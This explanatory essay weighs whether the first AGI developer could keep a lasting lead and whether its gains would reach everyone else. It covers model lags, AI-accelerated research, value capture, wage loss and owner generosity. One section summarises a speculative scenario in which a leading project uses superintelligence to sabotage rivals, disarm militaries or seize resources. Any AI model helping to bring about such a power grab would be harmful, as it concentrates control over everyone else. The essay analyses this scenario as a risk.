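Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag didn't change, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

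Even a constant lag is a strong assumption, because a follower can stay three months behind an accelerating leader only by accelerating too. Suppose two companies both double their capability every year, and the leader is three months ahead. The leader then progresses twice as fast for a year while the follower keeps its usual pace. At the end of that year, the leader is about 2.4 times as capable as the follower, which would need 15 months at its usual pace to reach the leader's current level.

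Where relative ability decides who wins, a short lag behind the first developer is reassuring only if progress stays slow. A company that reaches an invention a week before its rival may get the patent, and a slightly better trading system can take most of the profit. In other work, a follower only has to be good enough. If an AGI from last spring can design a cheap malaria vaccine, people can have the vaccine however far ahead the leader is now.

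### The case against one project racing ahead

The economist Robin Hanson has argued, most famously in a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a single AI project is unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small improvements by many different people. One project is tiny compared with the rest of the world, so to pull away it would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, even as its own ideas leaked out and its rivals traded theirs with one another.

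Ideas can leak in several ways. Staff who change jobs take with them what they know about which methods worked. A new product shows competitors that something is possible, which saves them from exploring dead ends. Rivals with access to a better model can train their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. And if the first company is making a lot of money, investors have a strong reason to fund a competitor.

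*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), by the economist behind the RAND model, argues that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, matching it usually gets cheaper over time, because chips improve, algorithms need less computing power and know-how spreads. The leader could still pull away faster and faster, even as last year's capabilities become cheap for everyone.

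Sytsma cites replies to this kind of scepticism from Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead could arise even if progress were gradual and continuous. Davidson argued in 2025 that a country that grew faster than the others could come to dominate through economic size alone. The lag calculation shows how Kokotajlo could be right, since steady but rapid doubling turns a lead of a few months into a large advantage without any sudden jump.

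A more direct reply to Hanson is that a project with AGI might not be tiny. If it can run a million AI researchers, it may have more research labour than the rest of its industry. But those researchers need chips to run on and more for their experiments, so a rival with similar hardware and a similar model could soon have a million of its own.

Sytsma adds that catching up in capability may not be enough. A shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for building strong models efficiently. Such efficiency can close a gap in capability while leaving gaps in deployment and infrastructure, so one economy might still dominate even if every country could build a leading model.

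Hanson's objection seems strongest when the leader sells what it builds, because customers and competitors can then study it. The imaginary company prevents competitors from distilling its full AGI by keeping it to itself, but it can't stop its staff from leaving with what they know. Whether a few months of secrecy would be enough depends on how much AI is already speeding up the leader's research.

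### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

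Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

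METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AI might be improving more slowly at messier work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation also bears on Hanson's objection, since it means Anthropic thinks it has useful knowledge that hasn't yet leaked.

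A twofold speed-up may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger change in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

- A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it as well as on better methods. If methods alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
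- Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the figure at about twelve. The estimate depends on a simple formula, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers in effect have ten days for every day that passes outside the company, and no rival could match that through ordinary hiring.

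Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more. Once Tadepalli accounts for this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. If Tadepalli is right, a leader's advantage depends more on chips, which rivals can also buy, and less on an AI research assistant that only the leader has.

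Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

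A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the latest leap in its models' abilities came from self-improvement, according to Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report. Google's research may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader by self-improvement than the report measured. The report is stronger evidence than an executive's remark in an interview because it included figures.

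METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, and Google DeepMind compared itself with its own past, so neither company's figures measure a lead over competitors. If only Anthropic is speeding up, this could be the start of a runaway lead. But if all the leading companies are speeding up together, no one of them would necessarily pull ahead of the others, though they might all pull ahead of everyone else.

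### How far behind are the rivals?

So far the leading companies have stayed close together. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the top than it had been since February. If METR is right, Anthropic had by then been improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate for a year, but it still had no clear lead in released models.

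The gap to open-weight models is larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

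Part of Kimi's lag reflects when Raschka measured it. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka finds that several major open-weight releases since 2024 were about two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and the first Kimi K3 was 95. These figures give no clear sign that the leaders are pulling further ahead.

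The gap also varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A leader could use an advantage in cybersecurity to protect its own secrets or attack its rivals.

Mozilla's figures are more encouraging for followers. The length of task that open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. It isn't safe to assume the rates will continue, because copying gets harder as a follower runs out of things to copy.

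All of these comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The imaginary company never releases its full AGI, so a public comparison would show only the weak version. Using one index for several years is also a problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks is a poor guide to how the gap has changed. Matching a score also doesn't give a follower the leader's customers or data centres.

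### What a winner could do with its lead

Forethought considers what would happen if AGI led quickly to superintelligence. The first project to get there might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, or disarm the other military powers without bloodshed. It might also outmanoeuvre everyone else without using force. It could stop others from developing superintelligence, through persuasion, sabotage or force, and take control of resources in space before anyone else.

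The last two possibilities matter most here because they would make a temporary lead permanent. A project six months ahead would no longer have to stay ahead if it could use those months to end the race. Under the distinction between selfish use and misuse, sabotage or force would be misuse, but persuasion and claiming unowned resources might not be.

Forethought describes this scenario as speculative and labels the note a work in progress. It also lists the possibility that not much happens, because AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and AI affects the wider world slowly. It thinks a project's power over everyone else would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid improvement lasted, and how far the project could manage without outside suppliers. Managing without suppliers would be hard for a company that buys its chips from other firms and its electricity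 from a public grid.

The winning project could also give its power away, for example by publishing its model or handing the weights to political leaders. But that would be the project's choice, and by default its governing board would have the final say over how its AGI behaved.

Other countries might act before they knew what the board had decided. Forethought warns that the prospect of one project ruling the world could drive governments outside it to steal its model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it militarily. Forethought therefore recommends promising those governments major benefits and credibly guaranteeing their sovereignty. A self-interested leading developer might accept that advice just to protect itself.

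A private company would have the most trouble keeping such a lead, since its own government could seize it. Forethought expects the government to do so, probably in haste and without involving other countries. That would end the company's control, but the state could then exclude people elsewhere.

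## Would the market pass the gains on to everyone else?

A company can stay ahead of its rivals for years and still keep very little of the value its technology creates. Customers usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them, and the threat of imitation holds prices down. Economists call the share of the value that the company keeps as profit "value capture". If the first developer of AGI captured only a small share, most people could gain a great deal from AGI even if the company cared only about money.

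### What innovators have usually kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus worked from the productivity of American businesses outside farming rather than valuing individual inventions. When productivity rises, goods become cheaper to make. The more of that saving innovators keep, the more slowly prices fall relative to costs and the more profits rise. From these relationships, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of a new saving at first, and that their share then shrank by about a fifth each year. An innovation that kept saving the economy $100 million a year would earn its maker about $7 million in the first year, $2.3 million five years later and less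 than $1 million after ten.

The 2.2% is an average, and some companies kept far more. It counts only profits above the normal return on capital, not ordinary dividends or inventors' salaries. Productivity statistics also miss many benefits that people don't pay for. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), the technology investor Alvin Wang Graylin cites an estimate that better smartphone cameras alone add about 0.63 percentage points a year to the growth of people's welfare, none of which is counted in GDP. Including such benefits would make the innovators' share even smaller.

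For AGI, a bigger difficulty is that innovators' profits fade largely because rivals copy them, which wouldn't happen to a developer with a durable lead. Even a small percentage of the gains could also be a very large sum. If AGI added $50 trillion a year to the world's output, 2.2% of that would be $1.1 trillion a year. Everyone else would still get nearly all the gain, but the owners' share would buy them a lot of influence.

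### One seller or many

A small example shows how much depends on competition. Suppose an AI service costs 20 per unit to supply, and demand for it is

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price and Q is the number of units people buy at that price. The keenest buyer would pay almost 100, the next slightly less, and so on down. A buyer's gain is the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay.

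If many companies sell the same service, competition pushes the price down to 20. People buy 80 units and gain ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200 between them, and the sellers make no profit.

A single seller who must charge everyone the same price earns (P − 20) × Q, which is (80 − Q) × Q. This is largest when Q is 40, so the price is 60, the seller earns 1,600 and the buyers keep 800. The other 800 is lost because the seller doesn't sell another 40 units that buyers value at more than the cost of supplying them.

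A single seller who can charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay sells all 80 units and takes the whole 3,200.

| | Units sold | Buyers gain | Sellers earn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sellers | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sellers | 53 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 356 |
| One seller, same price for all | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One seller, a separate price for each buyer | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

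The row for two sellers assumes they have equal costs and each decides how much to supply, given what the other supplies. Adding one rival raises the buyers' gain from 800 to 1,422. If the two compete on price instead and buyers don't care which one they use, the price could fall to 20.

The example leaves out the cost of developing the service, which for AI is enormous. No developer could recover that cost at a price of 20, so the service will exist only if developers can make some profit on each sale. High development costs also favour large companies, which can spread them over more customers. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but warn that economies of scale may concentrate the market later. One worry is that the market could tip, meaning that one company's lead attracts so many customers that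 rivals can no longer compete.

### Could an AGI seller charge each buyer the full value?

A seller can charge each buyer the most they would pay only if it knows that amount, can stop buyers from reselling to one another, and has no close competitor. Ordinary companies rarely manage this, and instead approximate it with student discounts and business-class seats.

An AGI seller would be better placed. It would run the system on its own computers, so it could see whether a customer was planning a billion-dollar merger or doing homework, and it could cut off anyone who resold access. It could also ask for a share of whatever the customer earned with the system. AI companies already tailor prices to a limited degree by negotiating separate discounts with large customers.

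Buyers have some defences. They can split up their work so that no supplier sees its purpose, or have their own AI negotiate for them. Reselling the output is also much easier than reselling access, since anyone who has the formula for a new drug can pass it on unless a patent forbids it. Human workers and weaker AI systems also limit what the seller can charge for jobs they can do, since nobody will pay $1 million for a contract that a human lawyer would draft for $10,000. They don't limit the price of a cure that nobody else can find.

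An AGI seller that tailored its price to each buyer could probably earn well over the 1,600 that a single price brings in, but seems unlikely to get all 3,200. It would also supply the poor, whom a single high price shuts out, but at prices that left them hardly better off than before.

### Using AGI instead of selling it

The owner could avoid the problem of pricing access by not selling access. Suppose many older companies make a product for 60 per unit, with the same demand as before. Competition keeps the price at 60, and buyers gain 800. A company with AGI works out how to make it for 20. If the company sold its AGI cheaply to all the manufacturers, competition would lower the price towards 20 and raise the buyers' gain towards 3,200.

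If the developer keeps the AGI and enters the industry itself, it can charge 59. It then makes every sale and earns 39 × 41 = 1,599. The buyers gain about 840, about 40 more than before AGI existed, and the older manufacturers close.

In principle, the company could earn almost as much by licensing the AGI for a fee of 39 per unit. But it would have to measure what each manufacturer made with the system, and licensing would give outsiders a chance to study and copy it. The harder it is to charge customers for the AGI's full value, or to keep them from helping rivals, the more attractive it becomes for the company to compete with its customers.

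Korinek and Vipra's other main worry is vertical integration, in which a company expands into its suppliers' or customers' business. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that vertical integration can cut costs and give customers a more coherent service, but can also make it hard for them to leave. Several AI products that appear to compete may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

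Some businesses already work this way. The hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies has long reserved its most successful fund, Medallion, mainly for its own staff, and sells other funds to outsiders. Its trading methods would be worth less if everybody used them.

Google's parent, Alphabet, owns a drug-discovery company called Isomorphic Labs, which gained only a short advantage from keeping the best version of an AI system to itself. In May 2024, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Isomorphic used it for its own drug projects and its partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, while outside scientists could use it through a website, with limits and a ban on commercial use. Google DeepMind gave academics the code six months later but kept the commercial ban. By then, other groups had built similar models, including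 some that companies could use freely.

Developers of general-purpose models have also held back their best work, usually for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025, it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Safety testing explains part of such delays, so they are weak evidence that developers plan to exclude customers.

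The most important in-house use of the best model is AI research, since selling the model would speed up rivals' research too. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for its public offering, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

Withholding AGI from every industry at once would be much harder, because the owner would need factories, laboratories, licences and customers in each one. Graylin, who worked on a Stanford study of 51 companies that had successfully adopted AI, reports that 77% of their hardest problems were matters such as poor data and redesigning how people worked. An AGI could help with those, but it couldn't skip a clinical trial. The owner would do best to keep its AGI for a few very profitable fields and sell access for the rest. This would pass on more of the gains than complete secrecy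 would.

### Are models becoming a cheap commodity?

Graylin thinks the first company to build AGI will capture far less of the gains than investors expect, because rivals will soon offer something nearly as good and most work doesn't need the best model. The gains would instead go to the businesses that use AI and then to their customers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf falls towards 40 cents, provided the bakeries compete.

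Graylin compares AI companies to Cisco, which sold much of the equipment behind the internet. In March 2000, Cisco was the world's most valuable company. Its shares then lost more than 85% of their value and took until December 2025 to recover, although its revenue kept growing and the internet transformed the economy. The comparison shows that investors can overpay for a company that is right about a technology, but since Cisco remained very profitable, it doesn't show that such a company captures little of the gains.

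Prices support Graylin's argument better. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The price of the best models has fallen more slowly. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens of input, down from $15 for the previous Opus model.

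The effect shows up in Anthropic's amended filing, which reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, excluding stock-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was the company's only profitable one in seven.

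OpenAI lost more. Its leaked 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Part of the value that these loss-making AI companies fail to keep goes to chipmakers and cloud providers, which are among the richest companies in the world, rather than to customers. According to MarketWatch, more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine months of 2026 went to computing and infrastructure. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

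Some figures are also evidence against the idea that models are a commodity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in that quarter. Anthropic would struggle to keep a margin like that if customers saw no difference between its models and other companies' models.

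Investors are betting that Anthropic will capture large gains. Its shares began trading in November 2026 at $111.50, which valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implied a value of about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic would need profits of almost $90 billion a year to earn 5% of that. It has also promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests it could struggle to pay them if demand for its products is close to saturation.

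Competition is holding profits down for now. But all these figures come from companies that sell fairly similar models to the same customers, so we can infer little from them about the imaginary company, which has no close rival and doesn't sell its full AGI. Most people would benefit from commodity prices only if rivals caught up with that system too.

### What if people no longer earn wages?

Cheap AI helps only people who can afford it, so only they receive the 3,200 that competition gives to buyers in the worked example. Most people's income comes from work, and economic growth has reached them largely through rising wages. If AI does most of the work, then, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) puts it, "wages cease to be a reliable mechanism for distributing claims on production".

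Economists track how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and shares, by measuring labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In American business, labour's share stayed a little above 60% for most of the late twentieth century and fell below that in the 2000s, well before current AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2019) explains why a new technology can hurt workers. When technology raises total output, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing in the market makes them do it. According to the paper, the technology increases inequality by giving innovators profits above the normal return and by changing what labour, land and capital are worth. If a machine can do a job for $5 an hour, employers have little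 reason to pay a person more than $5 to do it, however many companies make the machine.

Wages might recover as businesses invested in more equipment, if the economy could produce more of everything workers need to be productive. But land, energy and minerals may be limited. Their owners would then collect much of the gain, and in the worst case wages could fall below what people need to live on. Breaking up an AGI monopoly would reduce the innovator's profit but would not prevent this fall in wages. Korinek and Stiglitz think that taxes could in principle compensate the people who lose out.

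Competition between employers might even make the problem worse. Graylin describes a model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which laid-off workers stop spending, which hurts every business in the market. A company that automates gets all the savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales, so each company automates more than is good for all of them together.

A dispute began in December 2025, when the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate among people who are already rich. Trammell and Patel think this was mostly wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so adding more machines made workers scarcer and better paid. Once AI and robots can replace workers, they argue, nearly all income will go to owners of capital, and those who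 start out richest and save the most will pull further ahead.

The disagreement depends heavily on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, with K for capital and L for labour,

capital's income ÷ labour's income is proportional to (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker then rises fourfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 14%, because workers have become scarce relative to capital. If σ is 2, it rises to about 57%. Most estimates of σ for the past are below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push it far above 1.

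Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied that human work will keep its value because people will still want things that other people make and do. This has some force, but demand for work such as human singing and waiting tables would have to support billions of people. Mowshowitz also objected, but because he doubted that human owners could keep control of a fully automated economy or that their property rights would survive in it. If he is right, the outlook for wage earners is worse.

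Workers don't necessarily get poorer when labour's share of income falls. If the economy grew twentyfold while that share dropped from 60% to 5%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. AGI also replaces intellectual work first, which leaves nursing, building and other physical jobs until robots can do them. Graylin expects displaced workers to move into such services and make them more affordable. Customers would benefit, but prices would fall partly because competition for the jobs pushed wages down.

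The employment evidence so far is mixed. Graylin cites a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which found that early-career workers were already losing jobs in occupations exposed to AI. Ruan reviews several other studies. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption reduced employment across American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and commute. Albanesi and colleagues (2025) found that employment in Europe grew where exposure to AI was higher, mostly in skilled occupations, but they studied the years before generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that workers took up chatbots quickly, with only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years.

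Industrial robots had similarly mixed effects. Marciniak cites studies that found lower employment and wages in American areas with many robots, job losses in German manufacturing that other sectors made up for, and higher employment in Japan, where cheaper robots let companies expand.

None of these studies measures what AGI would do, since today's systems still leave people a great deal of intellectual work. The studies also mostly count jobs, which can hold steady while labour's share of income falls. The AI studies Ruan reviews date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the models of 2026 have affected jobs. They give no sign that mass unemployment had begun by then, but we would also expect steady employment shortly before the arrival of a technology that could replace most workers.

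## Would a self-interested winner share anyway, and how bad would it be if it did not?

If AGI ends most people's wages and the gains don't reach them through the market, they could still live well if AGI's owner chose to support them. Even an almost entirely selfish owner might do so, because it would own nearly everything and supporting everyone else would take very little of its wealth.

### How cheap could generosity be?

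An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility:

U = ln(c)

Here U is how well off the owner is, c is how much it keeps for itself, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of c raises U by about 0.69, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $10 billion to $20 billion.

Suppose the owner's yearly income is 1,000 times the present output of the whole world, and it gives away 1%. It loses

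ln(1,000) − ln(990) ≈ 0.01 units

while everyone else receives ten times present world output. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put world output at $81 trillion and the population at 7.6 billion, which would make the gift worth about $107,000 a year to each person. Someone who had been living on $3 a day would gain about 4.6 units, more than 450 times what the owner lost.

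On this formula, an owner loses 0.01 units by giving away 1% of their income, whatever that income is, so getting richer doesn't make them more willing to give away a given percentage. But the richer they are, the less they lose by giving away a fixed amount. The table shows how much an owner would lose by giving everyone else ten times present world output.

| Owner's income (present world output = 1) | Share given away | Owner's loss in units |
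|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to public spending. Paying every person $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output once the economy was 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but they cite Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every year, or even every month, after human-level AI arrives. If the economy reached about 3,750 times its 2017 size, the same payments would take only 0.1% of output.

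An owner with no concern at all for other people would give nothing, because even a tiny loss is a loss. But a little concern would be enough to make it give. If the owner valued its gifts on the same logarithmic scale as its own consumption, but with a hundredth of the weight, it would give away about 1% whatever its income. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They argue that when resources are vast, it matters less whether the owner gives 0.1% or 10% than whether it gives anything.

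Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more hopeful version. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but they can nearly always find someone else to help. If the owner thought each further unit of giving did as much good as the last, it would stop increasing its spending on itself at some point and give away everything above that. If it had an income of 1,000 and stopped at 10, it would give away 99%.

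Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find this very persuasive, partly because of how little billionaires give. They estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that the very rich end up giving away most of what they have. But 6% is more than the calculation requires, so an AGI owner who gave at the same rate as the average billionaire, and to people everywhere, would end poverty.

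But an average covers both generous and stingy billionaires, and a world with one winner would get only one of them. Existing poverty isn't much of a guide to what that winner would do, because no one has yet been rich enough to end world poverty for 1% of their income. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to 80,000 Hours, while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion together. Giving each of those 800 million people another $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, so the three fortunes would last little more than a year.

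### When generosity is expensive

The calculation assumes that the owner's wants level off, but some wants don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, who collect galaxies, or who want more and more shrines to themselves. For such an owner, giving away 1% means giving up 1% of everything it wants. We rarely notice these wants today because nobody can buy another thousand years of life, but AGI might make that possible.

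Generosity also costs more if the owner cares about rank. Imagine that its utility depends on the ratio between its income and everyone else's:

U = ln(owner's income ÷ everyone else's income)

If the owner has 1,000 and everyone else has 1, the same gift of 10 leaves the owner with 990 and everyone else with 11, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 90. The owner loses 2.4 units, about 240 times as much as before. Such an owner would rather keep other people poor even if helping them were free. An owner who enjoyed being obeyed might pay people well, but only while they did what it wanted.

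An owner with a strong ideology may believe that every spare resource should go to its cause, or may object to what people would do with the money. Bostrom and colleagues apply epsilon-magnanimity only to aims that people have little reason to oppose apart from the cost. Feeding the hungry probably qualifies. A religious school might not, because an owner who thought the religion was harmful would give it nothing, however little it cost.

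The winner may also be a group whose members don't trust one another, which can make sharing risky. If two factions have equal resources and the one with more always wins, a faction that gives away 2% could lose everything to one that gives away nothing. They could agree to give equal amounts, but each would have to check that the other had done it. But rivalry can also help outsiders, since a faction that needs popular support may share benefits to win it, as long as the public has something to offer in return.

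### The intelligence curse

Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens. 80,000 Hours points out that healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied nearly all of a government's revenue, that government would no longer need most people's work or taxes.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that powerful people and organisations will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as some resource-rich states neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, for example, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, arguing that citizens who can't contribute economically become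 a liability to the state. He says they can still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, which might give governments that restrict civil liberties an advantage over governments that don't.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the comparison with oil to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a government living on oil money doesn't have to tax its citizens. It therefore depends less on them and has money to buy off or suppress its opponents. Later writers reversed an old slogan to get "no representation without taxation".

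But oil states vary widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This is discouraging for AGI, because an owner with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a revolt.

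Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. People often contrast it with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people are very poor despite the country's enormous mineral wealth. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions were the cause. The reader also thought the essays' scenario implausible, because it seems to require that AI stop improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous.

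Smith and Waldner raise a more serious objection, though they study democracy rather than living standards. They accept that most published research finds that oil is bad for democracy, but they argue that the effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also argue that the evidence for a general curse disappears once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. Oil money arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democratic at the end of the last century. In recent decades, oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

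These findings weaken the case that AGI would make rulers neglect their people. They aren't strong evidence of the opposite, because every oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials, and an AGI state might not.

The intelligence curse and cheap generosity can also both be true, which would leave the owner without its main reason to share or its main reason not to. Whether it shares might then depend on quite small things, such as a little goodwill or a vote that still counts. Most pensioners no longer produce anything that their governments can tax, but governments still support them, partly because pensioners vote.

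### What would still be wrong after a gift?

If the owner gave away 1%, everyone else would get $107,000 a year. That should satisfy anyone who objected only to poverty, as long as the money reached everybody.

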